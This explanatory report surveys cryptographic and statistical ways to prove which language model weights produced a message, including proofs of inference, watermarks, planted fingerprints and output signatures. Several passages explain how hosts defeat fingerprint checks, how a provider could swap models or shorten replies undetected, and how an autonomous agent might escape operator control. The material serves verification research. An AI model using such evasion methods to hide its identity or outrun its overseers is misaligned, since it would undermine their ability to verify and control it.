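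The first attack of this kind by cryptographers, in 2020, required the network's exact numerical outputs. A 2024 attack required only the final label, such as "cat" or "dog", but its computation grew exponentially. A faster method followed in 2025. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete attack on trained deep networks using only labels. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

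These networks were tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each and about 14,000 weights. They sorted small pictures of digits or clothes. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than half a million times larger. Ito and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can submit any numbers as input, and that the network computes with high precision. A language model accepts only whole tokens, and the company running it usually rounds the weights and picks words partly at random. Nobody is close to copying a commercial language model this way.

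A signing circuit may nevertheless be easier to attack than its size suggests. The security proofs for signatures cover inputs made of bits, each 0 or 1. A circuit made of network weights will also accept 0.5, and the proofs don't cover what its outputs then reveal. An image classifier that accepts arbitrary numbers could therefore leak its key through queries, even though the signature scheme itself is unbroken. A developer can reduce this risk by rounding every input to 0 or 1 before it reaches the circuit. For a chat model, restricting inputs to whole tokens has much the same effect, as long as the company doesn't also let customers submit their own numerical inputs.

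## Deriving the weights from a key, or a key from the weights

A key hidden in a weight file is a separate piece of data, and anyone with the file may be able to use it or remove it. A developer can connect the key and the weights more closely by computing one from the other. Computing the weights from the key prevents anyone from passing off different weights as belonging to that key. The developer can also compute the key from the weights, so that nobody has to store it.

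### Computing the weights from the key

A key-derivation function takes a secret and a label and outputs as many random-looking bytes as the user asks for. The same secret and label always give the same bytes, and nobody can feasibly work back from the bytes to the secret. Some cryptocurrency wallets use this method to produce many keys from one master secret. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) uses the same method to produce the weights of a neural network.

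The network has only 416 weights, which take up 1,664 bytes at four bytes each. It takes five numbers as input, keeps an internal state of 16 numbers, and outputs five numbers. At each step it multiplies the input and the old state by its weights, adds the results, and limits each number to between −1 and 1 to get the new state. The input uses 80 of the weights, the old state 256, and the output 80.

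The agent runs on an ordinary computer and reports each step to Solana, a blockchain whose computers run programs that people publish on it. Suzuki's program keeps the agent's public record and accepts new entries only with a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof shows that a mathematical statement is true without revealing the information that would help someone establish it. In one kind, which NIST calls a proof of knowledge, the prover shows that they know a secret that fits some public data, such as the signing key that matches a verification key.

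To register an agent, its owner's software

1. picks a 32-byte secret x, which serves as the signing key, and computes the verification key V from it in the usual way for Ed25519;
2. expands x into 1,664 bytes with the key-derivation function, and hashes these bytes to get the weight commitment W;
3. produces a zero-knowledge proof that V and W come from the same x;
4. sends V, W and the proof to the program on Solana, which checks the proof and records V, W, a step count of zero and the hash of the starting state.

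For each later step, the software proves that weights with commitment W, starting from a state with the recorded hash, computed a new state with a new hash. It also signs the step number and the new hash with x. The program on Solana then makes four checks:

- the proof is valid;
- the signature matches V;
- the old state's hash is the one in the record;
- W is the commitment from registration.

If all four succeed, the program updates the record. The proof for a later step does not derive the weights from x again, because registration already established that link.

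The signature protects against outsiders who steal a copy of the weights, since they cannot compute x from the weights and so cannot sign. The weight commitment protects against the agent's operator, who has x and can sign anything, but cannot run different weights under the same identity without failing the last check.

### The trial run

Suzuki ran one agent for 2.36 days on Solana's test network, where the currency has no value. The agent took 166 steps, about one every 20 minutes, and the program rejected none of them. The operator's software restarted twice, once after a network outage, and resumed from the public record each time.

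Proving each step took about 39 seconds on a single consumer GPU, and the registration proof took about 48. Checking a step used about 18% of the computation that Solana allows in one transaction. A larger neural network would not increase that share, but its proofs would take more computation to produce. As Suzuki acknowledges, with only 416 weights it would take less computation to publish the weights and let anyone recompute each step, which would not reveal the signing key.

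Suzuki also tried to get invalid steps accepted. The program rejected substituted weights, a reused proof, and signatures that were missing, made with the wrong key or made on the wrong message. When two valid transactions tried to continue from the same state, the program accepted one and rejected the other. Because Suzuki wrote these attacks and held the agents' keys, the tests show only that the program carries out its checks. Protection against outsiders depends on the underlying cryptography.

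Another test compared the states of two agents with different keys over 20 steps with identical inputs. The average distance between them was 0.68, above the minimum of 0.1 that Suzuki had set in advance, while two agents with the same key did not diverge at all. All 500 additional simulated pairs with different keys also exceeded the minimum. These results are a useful check that the derivation works, but it would be surprising if different random networks behaved alike.

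### What the operator can still do

The signing key is held unencrypted on one computer. Suzuki lists theft of the key, including from that computer's memory, as an accepted risk. Whoever copies the key can do everything the agent can. The protocol has no way to move the agent's identity to a new key afterwards, so the owner can only abandon the identity and start again.

The operator can also decide what the network computes. In the basic version, the operator chooses the inputs and the proof keeps them secret. Rerunning a step with the same input gives the same output, but the operator can privately try thousands of inputs and submit the one whose output it prefers. An extended version requires a designated party to sign each input, but in Suzuki's runs the operator also held that party's key.

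The public record covers only what goes through this program. The operator could register the same key with another program or on another blockchain and build up a separate history there. It could also use the key to sign a document and email it to the engineering firm without running the network.

Anyone who secretly kept the random numbers from the proof system's one-time setup could forge proofs. The agent also signs with Ed25519, which uses one of the 256-bit curves whose security is now in doubt. Suzuki points out that an attacker who broke the curve could sign as the agent but would not learn the 32-byte secret, because Ed25519 hashes the secret before using it. The attacker would therefore not learn the weights. But the compact proofs also rely on elliptic curves, so an attacker might be able to forge them.

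The operator can stop the agent by no longer producing proofs. In the extended version, the program also deducts 10,000 lamports, Solana's smallest unit of currency, from the agent's account at every step. One agent went from 12 million to 10.32 million lamports in 168 steps. The program rejects any step once the balance is down to 10 million, so the agent would have stopped after 32 more steps unless somebody added money, which anyone can do.

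Suzuki treats these ways of stopping the agent as safeguards. An agent that could earn money, keep its key in an enclave and create child agents would no longer depend on one operator. Suzuki argues that developers should first build a way for a group to vote to pause such an agent.

### Why this does not work for a trained model

The key-derivation function gives the agent random weights, and Suzuki never trains them. A language model with random weights would output gibberish, so it could not review the firm's designs or write a confidentiality promise.

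A developer also cannot start with a trained model and look for a matching key. A 32-byte secret has 2^256 possible values, so the keys can produce at most 2^256 sets of weights. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^128,000,000,000 possible sets. Almost no trained model therefore has a matching key, and if one did, finding the key would mean reversing the derivation function.

The developer could use the key to generate the random weights from which training starts. But training changes nearly all of them, so the link to the key survives only if the developer can prove that every update was correct. Suzuki suggests such proofs as future work. For a large model, they would have to cover the whole training run.

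Most of the protection against substitution does not depend on the derivation. The program on Solana compares the weight commitment at each step with the registered one, and it could do the same for a trained model registered under an ordinary key, if someone could produce the proofs for a model of that size. The derivation also ensures that a key has only one set of weights wherever the owner registers it, and that the owner can choose those weights only by trying many keys. An engineering firm that has already tested a model and knows its weight commitment gains little from either guarantee.

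### Changing the weights under the same key

In another extension, the agent can replace its weights without changing its key. Its software computes new weights from the signing key, a counter and a 32-byte value that is supposed to summarise the agent's recent history. The program accepts the change under four conditions:

- a proof shows that the old and new weights both come from the registered key;
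- the old weights match the current record;
- the agent had already signed the history value;
- the agent signs the change itself.

Suzuki carried out one such change on the test network and seven during a 168-step run outside it.

This relaxes the rule that the weights stay fixed for the agent's lifetime, but it doesn't let the agent learn, since the new weights are as random as the old ones. Nothing checks the history value against the actual history, so the operator can try different values until it finds weights it likes, and it only has to produce a proof for the set it keeps.

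Suzuki regards the agent as the same individual after its weights change, because its key and public record continue. A firm that had tested the agent's behavior would be dealing with a different network that uses the old one's signing key. The firm would have to look up the current weight commitment before relying on its earlier tests.

### Computing the key from the weights

Deriving the key from the weights works for any model, trained or not. A program hashes the weight file together with a label such as "signing key" and uses the 32-byte result as the seed of an ML-DSA key. Nobody has to store the key or deliver it to each new server, because any computer that can run the model can compute it.

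The program must hash the whole file again with the label rather than use a hash the developer has published. Publishers such as NVIDIA release file hashes with signed models, and if the signing key depended only on those hashes, anyone who read them could sign without having the weights.

Even a careful version lets anyone who has the weights sign. For an open model, that means anyone who downloads it, and for a private model, the developer, any engineer with access to the files, and possibly the cloud company. The agent software computes the key from the file and can sign a message without running the model. Someone with brief access to the weights could also compute the 32-byte seed and copy that instead of a terabyte of weights.

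Chase and Lysyanskaya's *On Signatures of Knowledge* defines a kind of signature that avoids this last problem. It attaches a message to a proof that the signer knows some secret. In Schnorr's scheme, a simple case, the signature shows that the signer knows an x for which y = g^x. With the weights as the secret and the weight commitment as the public data, the signature would show that someone who has these weights signed this message. The signer would need the whole file each time, and the proof would have to cover hashing all of it, which would take a lot of computation for a large model. The developer could still sign without involving the model.

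A key derived from the weights is useful for proving possession of them. For example, a whistleblower could prove to a journalist that they had a leaked model without handing it over. But the engineering firm needs to know which of the people and programs with access to the weights made the promise, and the signature does not distinguish them.

Storage companies have used keys derived from the data itself. If two customers encrypt the same file with a key computed from that file, they get identical encrypted files, so the company has to store only one copy. Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart named this message-locked encryption. It suits storage but not signatures because, by design, customers with the same file have the same key.

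In *DupLESS* (2013), the same three cryptographers warn that the method is also vulnerable when an attacker knows that a file belongs to a known set, because the attacker can try every candidate. For example, if a company runs an open model compressed with standard software, an attacker could compress the same model with each common setting, compute the keys and see which one matches the company's verification key. Bellare and colleagues propose a separate server that helps customers compute their keys. With such a server, having the weights would no longer be enough to get the signing key, but whoever ran the server would have power over the key.

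A secret in the hardware can also tie a key to one machine, as it does in sealed storage. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) describes devices that compute an identity value from such a secret and a hash of the first code they run. If a device used the weight commitment instead of the code's hash, a copy of the weights on another machine would give a different key, but the model's key would also change if its operator moved it to new hardware.

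Changing even one bit of the weights also changes a key computed from them, so every fine-tuned or compressed version gets a new identity. The developer could use the old key to sign a statement naming the new one as its replacement, but so could anyone else with the old weights. If the key leaks, the developer can get a new one by randomly changing the last digits of a few hundred weights. This should hardly affect the model's answers, but the result would look like a different model to anyone checking signatures.

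### Proving knowledge of a mark in the weights

A developer can also leave the trained weights mostly as they are and add a secret mark, or watermark. *ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a published network contains the owner's watermark without revealing the watermark. It builds on DeepSigns, an earlier method in which the owner fine-tunes the network so that secret inputs produce a recognisable pattern in its activations.

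To check for the mark, a program runs the secret inputs through the network up to a chosen layer, averages the activations and multiplies them by a secret matrix. It converts the results to bits and compares them with the owner's 32-bit watermark. The zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody carried out this calculation correctly on the published weights and that the bits matched.

For a network of about 670,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, producing the proof took 45 seconds and checking it took 29 milliseconds. The proof was 128 bytes long, but each person checking it also needed a 16-megabyte verification key for the proof system. The calculation covered only the first hidden layer, where Sheybani and colleagues assumed the watermark was.

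The proof has a serious gap if the person claiming ownership is dishonest. The inputs, matrix and watermark are all secret, and the protocol does not require the claimant to fix them in advance. An impostor could pick any inputs and matrix, run the published network, declare the resulting 32 bits to be their watermark, and produce a valid proof. Sheybani and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the claimant follows the protocol. A better version would require owners to publish a hash of their secrets before releasing the model, and to prove that they used those same secrets. If the bits behave like coin flips, an unrelated network would then match by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases.

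A watermark has two advantages over a key computed from the weights. Only those who know the secret can use it, so downloading the model is not enough to claim it. It can also survive some changes to the weights. Sheybani and colleagues describe DeepSigns as robust to fine-tuning and to pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. But the proof identifies whoever knows the secret, normally the developer, as the network's owner, and does not show who wrote a particular message.

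More recent work covers language models. *SAME* (2026) presents a watermark for open models that is meant to remain detectable after other people change the weights or how they run the model. The owner checks for it by sending the model encoded questions and comparing its answers with the expected ones. *PVMark* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to watermarks in a language model's text, so that owners can show they ran the detection honestly without revealing the secret key.

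## Identifying weights by patterns in their outputs

A watermark can identify a model only if the model's owner added one. Language models' outputs also contain a pattern that nobody deliberately added, because the last steps of the computation can produce only certain combinations of numbers. If the engineering firm could recognise that pattern, it could check which weights produced its confidentiality promise without relying on a chip maker.

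### An ellipse set by the final layers

Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It derives these scores from a much shorter list of numbers called the hidden state. Llama 3 70B, for example, has 128,256 tokens and a hidden state of 8,192 numbers. As Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain, the scores therefore always lie on an ellipse, or rather on its equivalent in thousands of dimensions. The derivation has three steps:

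1. Almost every current model normalises the hidden state, which means rescaling it to a fixed length. If that length is 1, the possible hidden states form the surface of a sphere.
2. The model multiplies each number by a learned factor γ, adds a learned shift β, and multiplies the result by a matrix W to get one score per token. These operations stretch, rotate and move the sphere, which turns it into an ellipse.
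3. Companies that reveal anything usually reveal the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, not the scores. The two differ only by a constant added to every token, and subtracting the average removes it. The averaged-out numbers also lie on an ellipse.

To test a set of log-probabilities, a verifier subtracts their average, undoes W, subtracts β and divides by γ. If the result has length 1, the log-probabilities lie on the model's ellipse. The difference from 1 measures how far they are from it.

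Suppose a toy model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, with γ equal to (2, 1) and β equal to zero, and W turns two numbers a and b into the scores a, b and −(a + b). The normalised state (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Multiplying by γ and applying W gives the scores 1.2, 0.8 and −2.0, and the probabilities are about 58.4%, 39.2% and 2.4%. The verifier takes their logarithms, −0.537, −0.937 and −3.737, and subtracts the average, −1.737, to recover the scores. Dividing the first two scores by 2 and 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) again, with length 1. If a different model produced the scores 1, 1 and −2, the same division would give (0.5, 1), which has length 1.12, so those scores did not come from the first model.

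Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. The models have different vocabularies, so the researchers first translated each one's outputs into the others' format. The model that had produced the outputs was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished Olmo 2 from the version saved just before the end of its training. The test needed the scores for only one token, whereas a text watermark needs a longer passage.

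But the ellipse depends only on W, γ and β. Training that changes these parameters moves the ellipse, while fine-tuning only the earlier layers does not, even if it greatly changes the model's behavior. Compressing the weights should make no difference either, because companies rarely compress the final layer. A developer could therefore retrain the earlier layers until the model leaked secrets, and the firm would still find a perfect match, whereas a weight commitment would reveal the change.

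### What a forgery would cost

As far as anyone knows, an outsider has to work out the whole ellipse before producing new scores that lie on it. For a hidden state of d numbers, that takes about d(d + 3)/2 complete sets of scores, or 8.4 million when d is 4,096. Companies reveal only a few scores per request, so the price of collecting these sets grows roughly with the cube of d. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, it would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, a small model, and about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their estimate for a model with 70 billion parameters was over $16 million, assuming that it cost as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo.

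The attacker then has to fit an ellipse to the data, which takes time proportional to the sixth power of d. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would take thousands of years for a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 processor cores, but warned readers to take such extrapolations "with a grain of salt". They had timed the method only for d up to 256, and going from there to 8,192 multiplies the time by about a billion. They also could not rule out a shortcut that finds new points without finding the ellipse, so they call the signature forgery-resistant, not unforgeable.

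*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a model from the order in which it ranks tokens from most to least likely, without the probabilities. A model can produce very few of the possible orders. With seven tokens and a hidden state of three numbers, a random matrix allowed 352 of the 5,040 orders, or 7%, and the share shrinks quickly as models grow. The paper proves that finding a matrix that fits a given set of orders is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. The typical case might still be easy, and faking a single output might not require finding the matrix.

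Even small changes to the weights can break this pattern. After one training step, which changed no weight by more than 0.000122, the altered model could not have produced any of the 100 orders tested. The pattern is therefore a good test for leaked weights, but a poor way to recognise a model after fine-tuning.

### A shared secret instead of a public key

In a message authentication code, the sender and recipient share a secret key. The sender uses it to compute a short tag for each message, and the recipient recomputes the tag to check it. Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipse to the key in such a code. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, which is not true of ML-DSA or Schnorr signatures.

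In the toy example, a verifier who knows γ and W can pick another point on the circle, such as (0.8, 0.6), and compute the scores 1.6, 0.6 and −2.2. These scores pass the test although no model produced them. If the firm could check its own promise this way, it could also have invented the promise, so a court would have little reason to believe it. The developer can always produce valid scores, and anyone can do so for an open model. Checking token orders also requires W, so it has the same problem.

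Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the law could require companies to give their ellipses to a trusted third party. If a developer denied that its model had produced a text, the third party could check the customer's copy of the scores, which the customer could not have forged. The check would make it harder for the developer to disown the promise to the firm, but it would not show that the model had written the promise.

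A customer could also rearrange genuine scores, because the pattern covers each token's scores separately and does not link them to the tokens before and after. They could collect outputs until they had one in which "we" was the most likely token, another in which it was "promise", and so on, and then string them together into a sentence the model never wrote. A developer could guard against this by keeping every output its model produces, though that may be expensive. Alternatively, the third party could use a trained model, which can often reconstruct the preceding text from the scores, and check whether the sentence matches. A spliced sentence would not.

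The firm also needs the log-probabilities of at least as many tokens as the hidden state has numbers. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave any access to log-probabilities, and that access covered only a few models and required workarounds.

### Planted trigger questions

The owner of a model has to add a fingerprint deliberately if it is to work through ordinary text. Before releasing the weights, the owner secretly trains the model to give a particular answer to each of a set of trigger questions. Anyone who later suspects that a service runs on those weights can ask it the questions and check for those answers.

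*OML*, by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, builds a licensing system on models trained to give specific answers to trigger questions. A company that hosts the model must get signed permission for every request. Testers pose as customers and ask the trigger questions, and if the trained answer comes back without a matching permission, the host loses a deposit. Each question works only once, because the host can block it after seeing it. With 1,024 questions, a host that gets permission for less than 98.6% of its requests has less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection.

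Fine-tuning removes some fingerprints. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 50,000 instructions, 712 of 1,024 fingerprints survived, but only 1,171 survived when there were 8,192. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, had more success with answers that are sensible but uncommon, so the training has less to change. They planted 24,576 fingerprints in an 8-billion-parameter model without much loss of quality. When they planted 8,192, over 60% survived fine-tuning.

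A match can be strong evidence of where a model came from. If the owner picks each answer at random from three plausible candidates, an unrelated model should give the chosen answer at most a third of the time. The bound in Nasery and Hayase's paper then puts the chance of such a model matching at least 70 of 100 answers below one in 400 billion. As with ZKROWNN's watermarks, a match is evidence only if the owner fixed the answers beforehand.

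Hosts who try to hide a model's origin are much harder to catch. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) tests ten schemes against a host who has the weights and knows the method but not the questions. For eight of them, including the one with sensible but uncommon answers, every fingerprint check failed. Planting a fingerprint leaves the model unusually sure of the trained answer, so in one attack the host discards the most likely tokens when the model's confidence is suspiciously high. Ordinary customers hardly notice the difference. The most resistant scheme, which failed 65% of the time, spreads a statistical signal over many answers instead of relying on exact wording.

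Several designs also do not rely on exact matches. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes training a model to end its answers on one subject with sentences that follow secret templates. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) recovers the owner's identity from many imperfect answers. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and searches for wordings that make the original model, and ideally its fine-tuned descendants, switch to an unlikely answer. These designs may cope better with ordinary changes, but a host determined to defeat them is harder to resist. *Stemma* (2026), another method for recognising descendants, explicitly assumes that the provider does not adapt its model to evade the test.

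The firm, by contrast, has to worry about the model's owner, the developer, who knows every trigger question and could train a cheaper model to give the same answers. A match would then show who trained the model, but not whether it is the one the firm tested.

### Comparing many answers

The firm can also compare models without the developer's help. It asks the same questions many times during its tests and again later, then checks whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from one model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) formalized this comparison as a statistical test.

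The questions can be very simple, because language models are bad at choosing at random. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) compared 165 models using ten requests like this in four languages. When set to make both error rates equal, the test accepted 7.3% of impostors and rejected 7.3% of genuine models. A shorter version with 240 one-word answers costs a few cents at most, even for expensive models.

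Heavy fine-tuning can erase this pattern. One NVIDIA model derived from Llama gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. An auditor who has the original training data can do better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports very strong statistical evidence of descent for all but four of about 40 fine-tuned models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect very small changes. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied, so that a slight shift in the weights changes which one is more likely. The method detects that a model has changed, but doesn't show whether the replacement is a lightly updated version or an unrelated model.

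Resellers do sometimes substitute a different model for the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a fingerprint check on 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Each endpoint was sold as access to one named model, and 11 failed. The researchers stress that a match supports a claim of identity but does not prove it, and that passing once does not show what a service will run later.

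A provider that sends only some requests to another model is harder to catch, partly because honest providers also differ in their settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) corrects for these differences and wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests, it caught a provider that sent 10% of them to another model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. But in one condition, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never caught the substitution, even with 400 requests.

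The confidentiality promise is a single answer, so if the developer sent only that request to a different model, an audit of 200 other answers would not reveal the switch. *DiFR* (2025) points out that many texts are consistent with a model's overall habits, whereas rerunning the model with the same random choices makes it hard to substitute another model undetected. The firm can do this rerun only if it has the weights or the help of someone who does.

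### What a pattern adds to the promise

The best evidence the firm could get this way is a full set of log-probabilities for every token of the promise, checked by a third party that holds the ellipse. This would be most useful if the firm bought access through a reseller. The reseller cannot forge the scores because it does not have the weights, so a match would show that it had not used a cheaper model to write the promise. A match would not show that the reseller had passed on the whole conversation unaltered. If the firm distrusts the developer, a match is no better evidence than the developer's word, because the developer has the weights and could forge the scores.

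Even a genuine match doesn't show whether the model agreed to anything. The scores lie on the ellipse for every token a model produces, including those in a sentence that a customer asked it to repeat, or in the one agreement that a developer got in 5,000 runs. Every instance of the model also has the same ellipse, so the firm could not distinguish the instance that promised confidentiality from another that had offered the firm's competitor a summary of the designs.

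## Proving that committed weights produced a message

Anyone who has a model's weights can fake its output pattern, so a match gives the engineering firm no protection against the developer. A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that weights with a given commitment turned a given prompt into a given output. Even the developer cannot feasibly produce one for a false statement, and checking one requires neither the weights nor special hardware. The firm could store the proof with its confidentiality promise and show both to a court in 2028.

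### The statement

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, write the customer's check as

Verify(A, x, y, c, π) = accept or reject

where A is the architecture (the number and size of the layers and how they connect), x the prompt, y the output, c the weight commitment and π the proof. The check should accept only if there are weights w with commitment c such that the architecture A, run with w on x, gives y. Only w is secret.

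The prover must later be able to reveal single values from the commitment and show that they belong to it, so the commitment is usually not a plain hash of the weight files. In some systems anyone with the weights can recompute it, while others add random data so that it reveals nothing about the weights, not even whether a guess at them is correct.

### From a neural network to equations

Proof systems work with equations between whole numbers, usually taken as remainders after division by a prime. For example, a unit might multiply its inputs, 3 and 2, by weights w₁ and w₂, add the results, and replace a negative sum with zero. The equation z = 3w₁ + 2w₂ describes the sum. A table lists the permitted pairs of sum and output, such as (2, 2) and (−7, 0), and the prover shows that z and the unit's output are one of these pairs.

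A dishonest prover can exploit remainders. If the prime p were 23 and the true sum were 25, the prover could claim that the sum was 2, which has the same remainder. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and also proves limits on the intermediate numbers, so that none of them can exceed the prime undetected.

Rounding is another problem. Models normally compute with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change depending on the order of the additions or the other requests in the same batch. Solberg therefore converts the model into an integer version that has exactly one correct output for each input. The conversion changes the model somewhat. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The firm should test the integer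 version, because the developer's proofs cover promises made by that version.

For a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's prover has to commit to about 600 billion numbers. A verifier cannot go through them all, so many systems combine the equations into one large sum and use a method called sumcheck, which Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, explain. Suppose the prover claims that h(a, b) = 3a + 2b + ab adds up to 11 over the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1. (The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6.)

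1. The prover adds up over b only and sends the result, 7a + 2. The verifier checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The verifier picks a random a, say 5, where 7a + 2 is 37. The prover sends h(5, b) = 7b + 15, and the verifier checks that 15 and 22 add up to 37.
3. The verifier picks a random b, say 4, where 7b + 15 is 43, and computes h(5, 4) itself, which is also 43.

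A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the wrong formula would almost certainly give a wrong value at the random a, and the prover would have to defend that value in the next step. The verifier computes h only once, and a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

In a real proof, the last step needs a value that depends on the weights. The prover supplies it, along with evidence that it matches the commitment. The prover also derives the "random" picks by hashing everything sent so far, so the firm can check the finished proof at any time.

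Each value the prover supplies reveals a little about the weights. Solberg's system does not prevent this, and he estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a private model completely. A zero-knowledge system mixes enough random numbers into the committed data and the messages to mask every value the prover must supply.

### What proofs cost

In 2024 the system zkLLM proved the output of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Proving an output with later systems still took much longer than generating it. Sanjaya and colleagues timed zkGPT, a 2025 system, on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds on a machine with 192 processor cores, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds it took to run the model.

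Beyond 16 cores, zkGPT hardly got any faster because the cores were waiting for memory. zkComposer divides the model's layers, and optionally the text, into parts and proves them separately. The prover commits once to the numbers passed between two parts and uses that commitment in both proofs, so the second part must start with the same numbers the first part ended with. This made proofs for GPT-2 up to 6.84 times faster. Even with the largest gain, proving would still be more than 200 times slower than running the model.

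In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that its researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU.

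*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives two reasons for the prover's speed. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, and the prover's work grows with that smaller number. The GPU also proves requests in batches after the model has finished writing, when it can process a whole text at once, as models do with prompts. The overhead is about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary processing, and about 94 times at the heaviest load (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

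FlashProve's default proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens and checks only that the token after it is the model's most likely one. A promise of 60 tokens would therefore need 60 proofs. In batches of 24, these would take one GPU about 11 minutes and fill 1.1 gigabytes, and the firm would need about 17 minutes to check them. That is acceptable for one important promise but not for ordinary conversation. An optional setting checks a whole reply in one proof, but by a looser standard than whether each token is the most likely one. The firm's design file would not fit in the window, but the conversation up to the promise might, because the file is uploaded afterward.

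Solberg notes that FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Suppose the model wrote "We will keep the designs confidential unless our terms change", and the developer delivered only the first six words. Every proof would still be valid. The firm should ask for one more proof, that the model's next token was the end-of-reply marker. Solberg's own system checks for this marker, along with every token and the random choices between tokens.

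The table compares these two systems with FlashProve-Next, which checks only a sample of the computation. The researchers used different GPUs, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion |
| Proving time | About 225 seconds for 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds for one proof |
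| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB | 8 MB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

FlashProve's random data eventually runs out. One commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and lasts for 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. A busy service would use that up well before the end of 2028 and would presumably have to publish a new commitment. The firm could not tell whether the new commitment contained the same weights unless the developer also proved that.

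The firm also has to trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Mistakes in the verifier matter most to the firm, because a faulty prover cannot get a false promise past a correct verifier, although it might leak the weights.

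### Checking only a sample

Proving every step takes a lot of computation, so some researchers check a few steps chosen at random. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover commits to all the numbers inside the network and reveals only those along a path through it. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388.3 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. But the proof reveals the weights on the path, and checking one path is likely to miss a small change elsewhere.

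Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a separate project despite its name, aims to sample without revealing the weights and without an integer version of the model. The method has four steps:

1. The provider publishes one commitment to the weights it actually runs, its number formats, its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing tokens.
2. The model answers as usual, while extra software records the numbers that pass between blocks of the computation.
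3. The provider commits to this record, and a hash picks the blocks and tokens to check. Expensive blocks are more likely to come up.
4. The proof recomputes each chosen block from its recorded inputs and accepts the recorded output if it is within a published rounding tolerance.

Rounding differences do not build up, because each check starts again from recorded numbers. The method assumes that the provider's software stays within the published tolerances. In Song's tests on five models, the check would not have rejected any honest computation.

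If half the computation is wrong, one random check misses the problem half the time, and 105 checks all miss it with probability 2^−105. A dishonest provider can keep altering its record until the hash picks convenient blocks. Song allows for 2^64 such attempts, after which the chance of escaping detection is still only about 2^−41. The full scheme makes 105 checks in each of three categories, 315 in total.

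By default, though, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or break the rule for choosing tokens just under half of the time, and always pass. Song chose this limit to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, which makes nearly the whole reply wrong. The limit is far too loose for checking a promise, which a provider could reverse by adding the word "not", a change of one token. Song says the scheme does not prevent small changes to the output. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving work, and would still allow a single added "not" in most replies.

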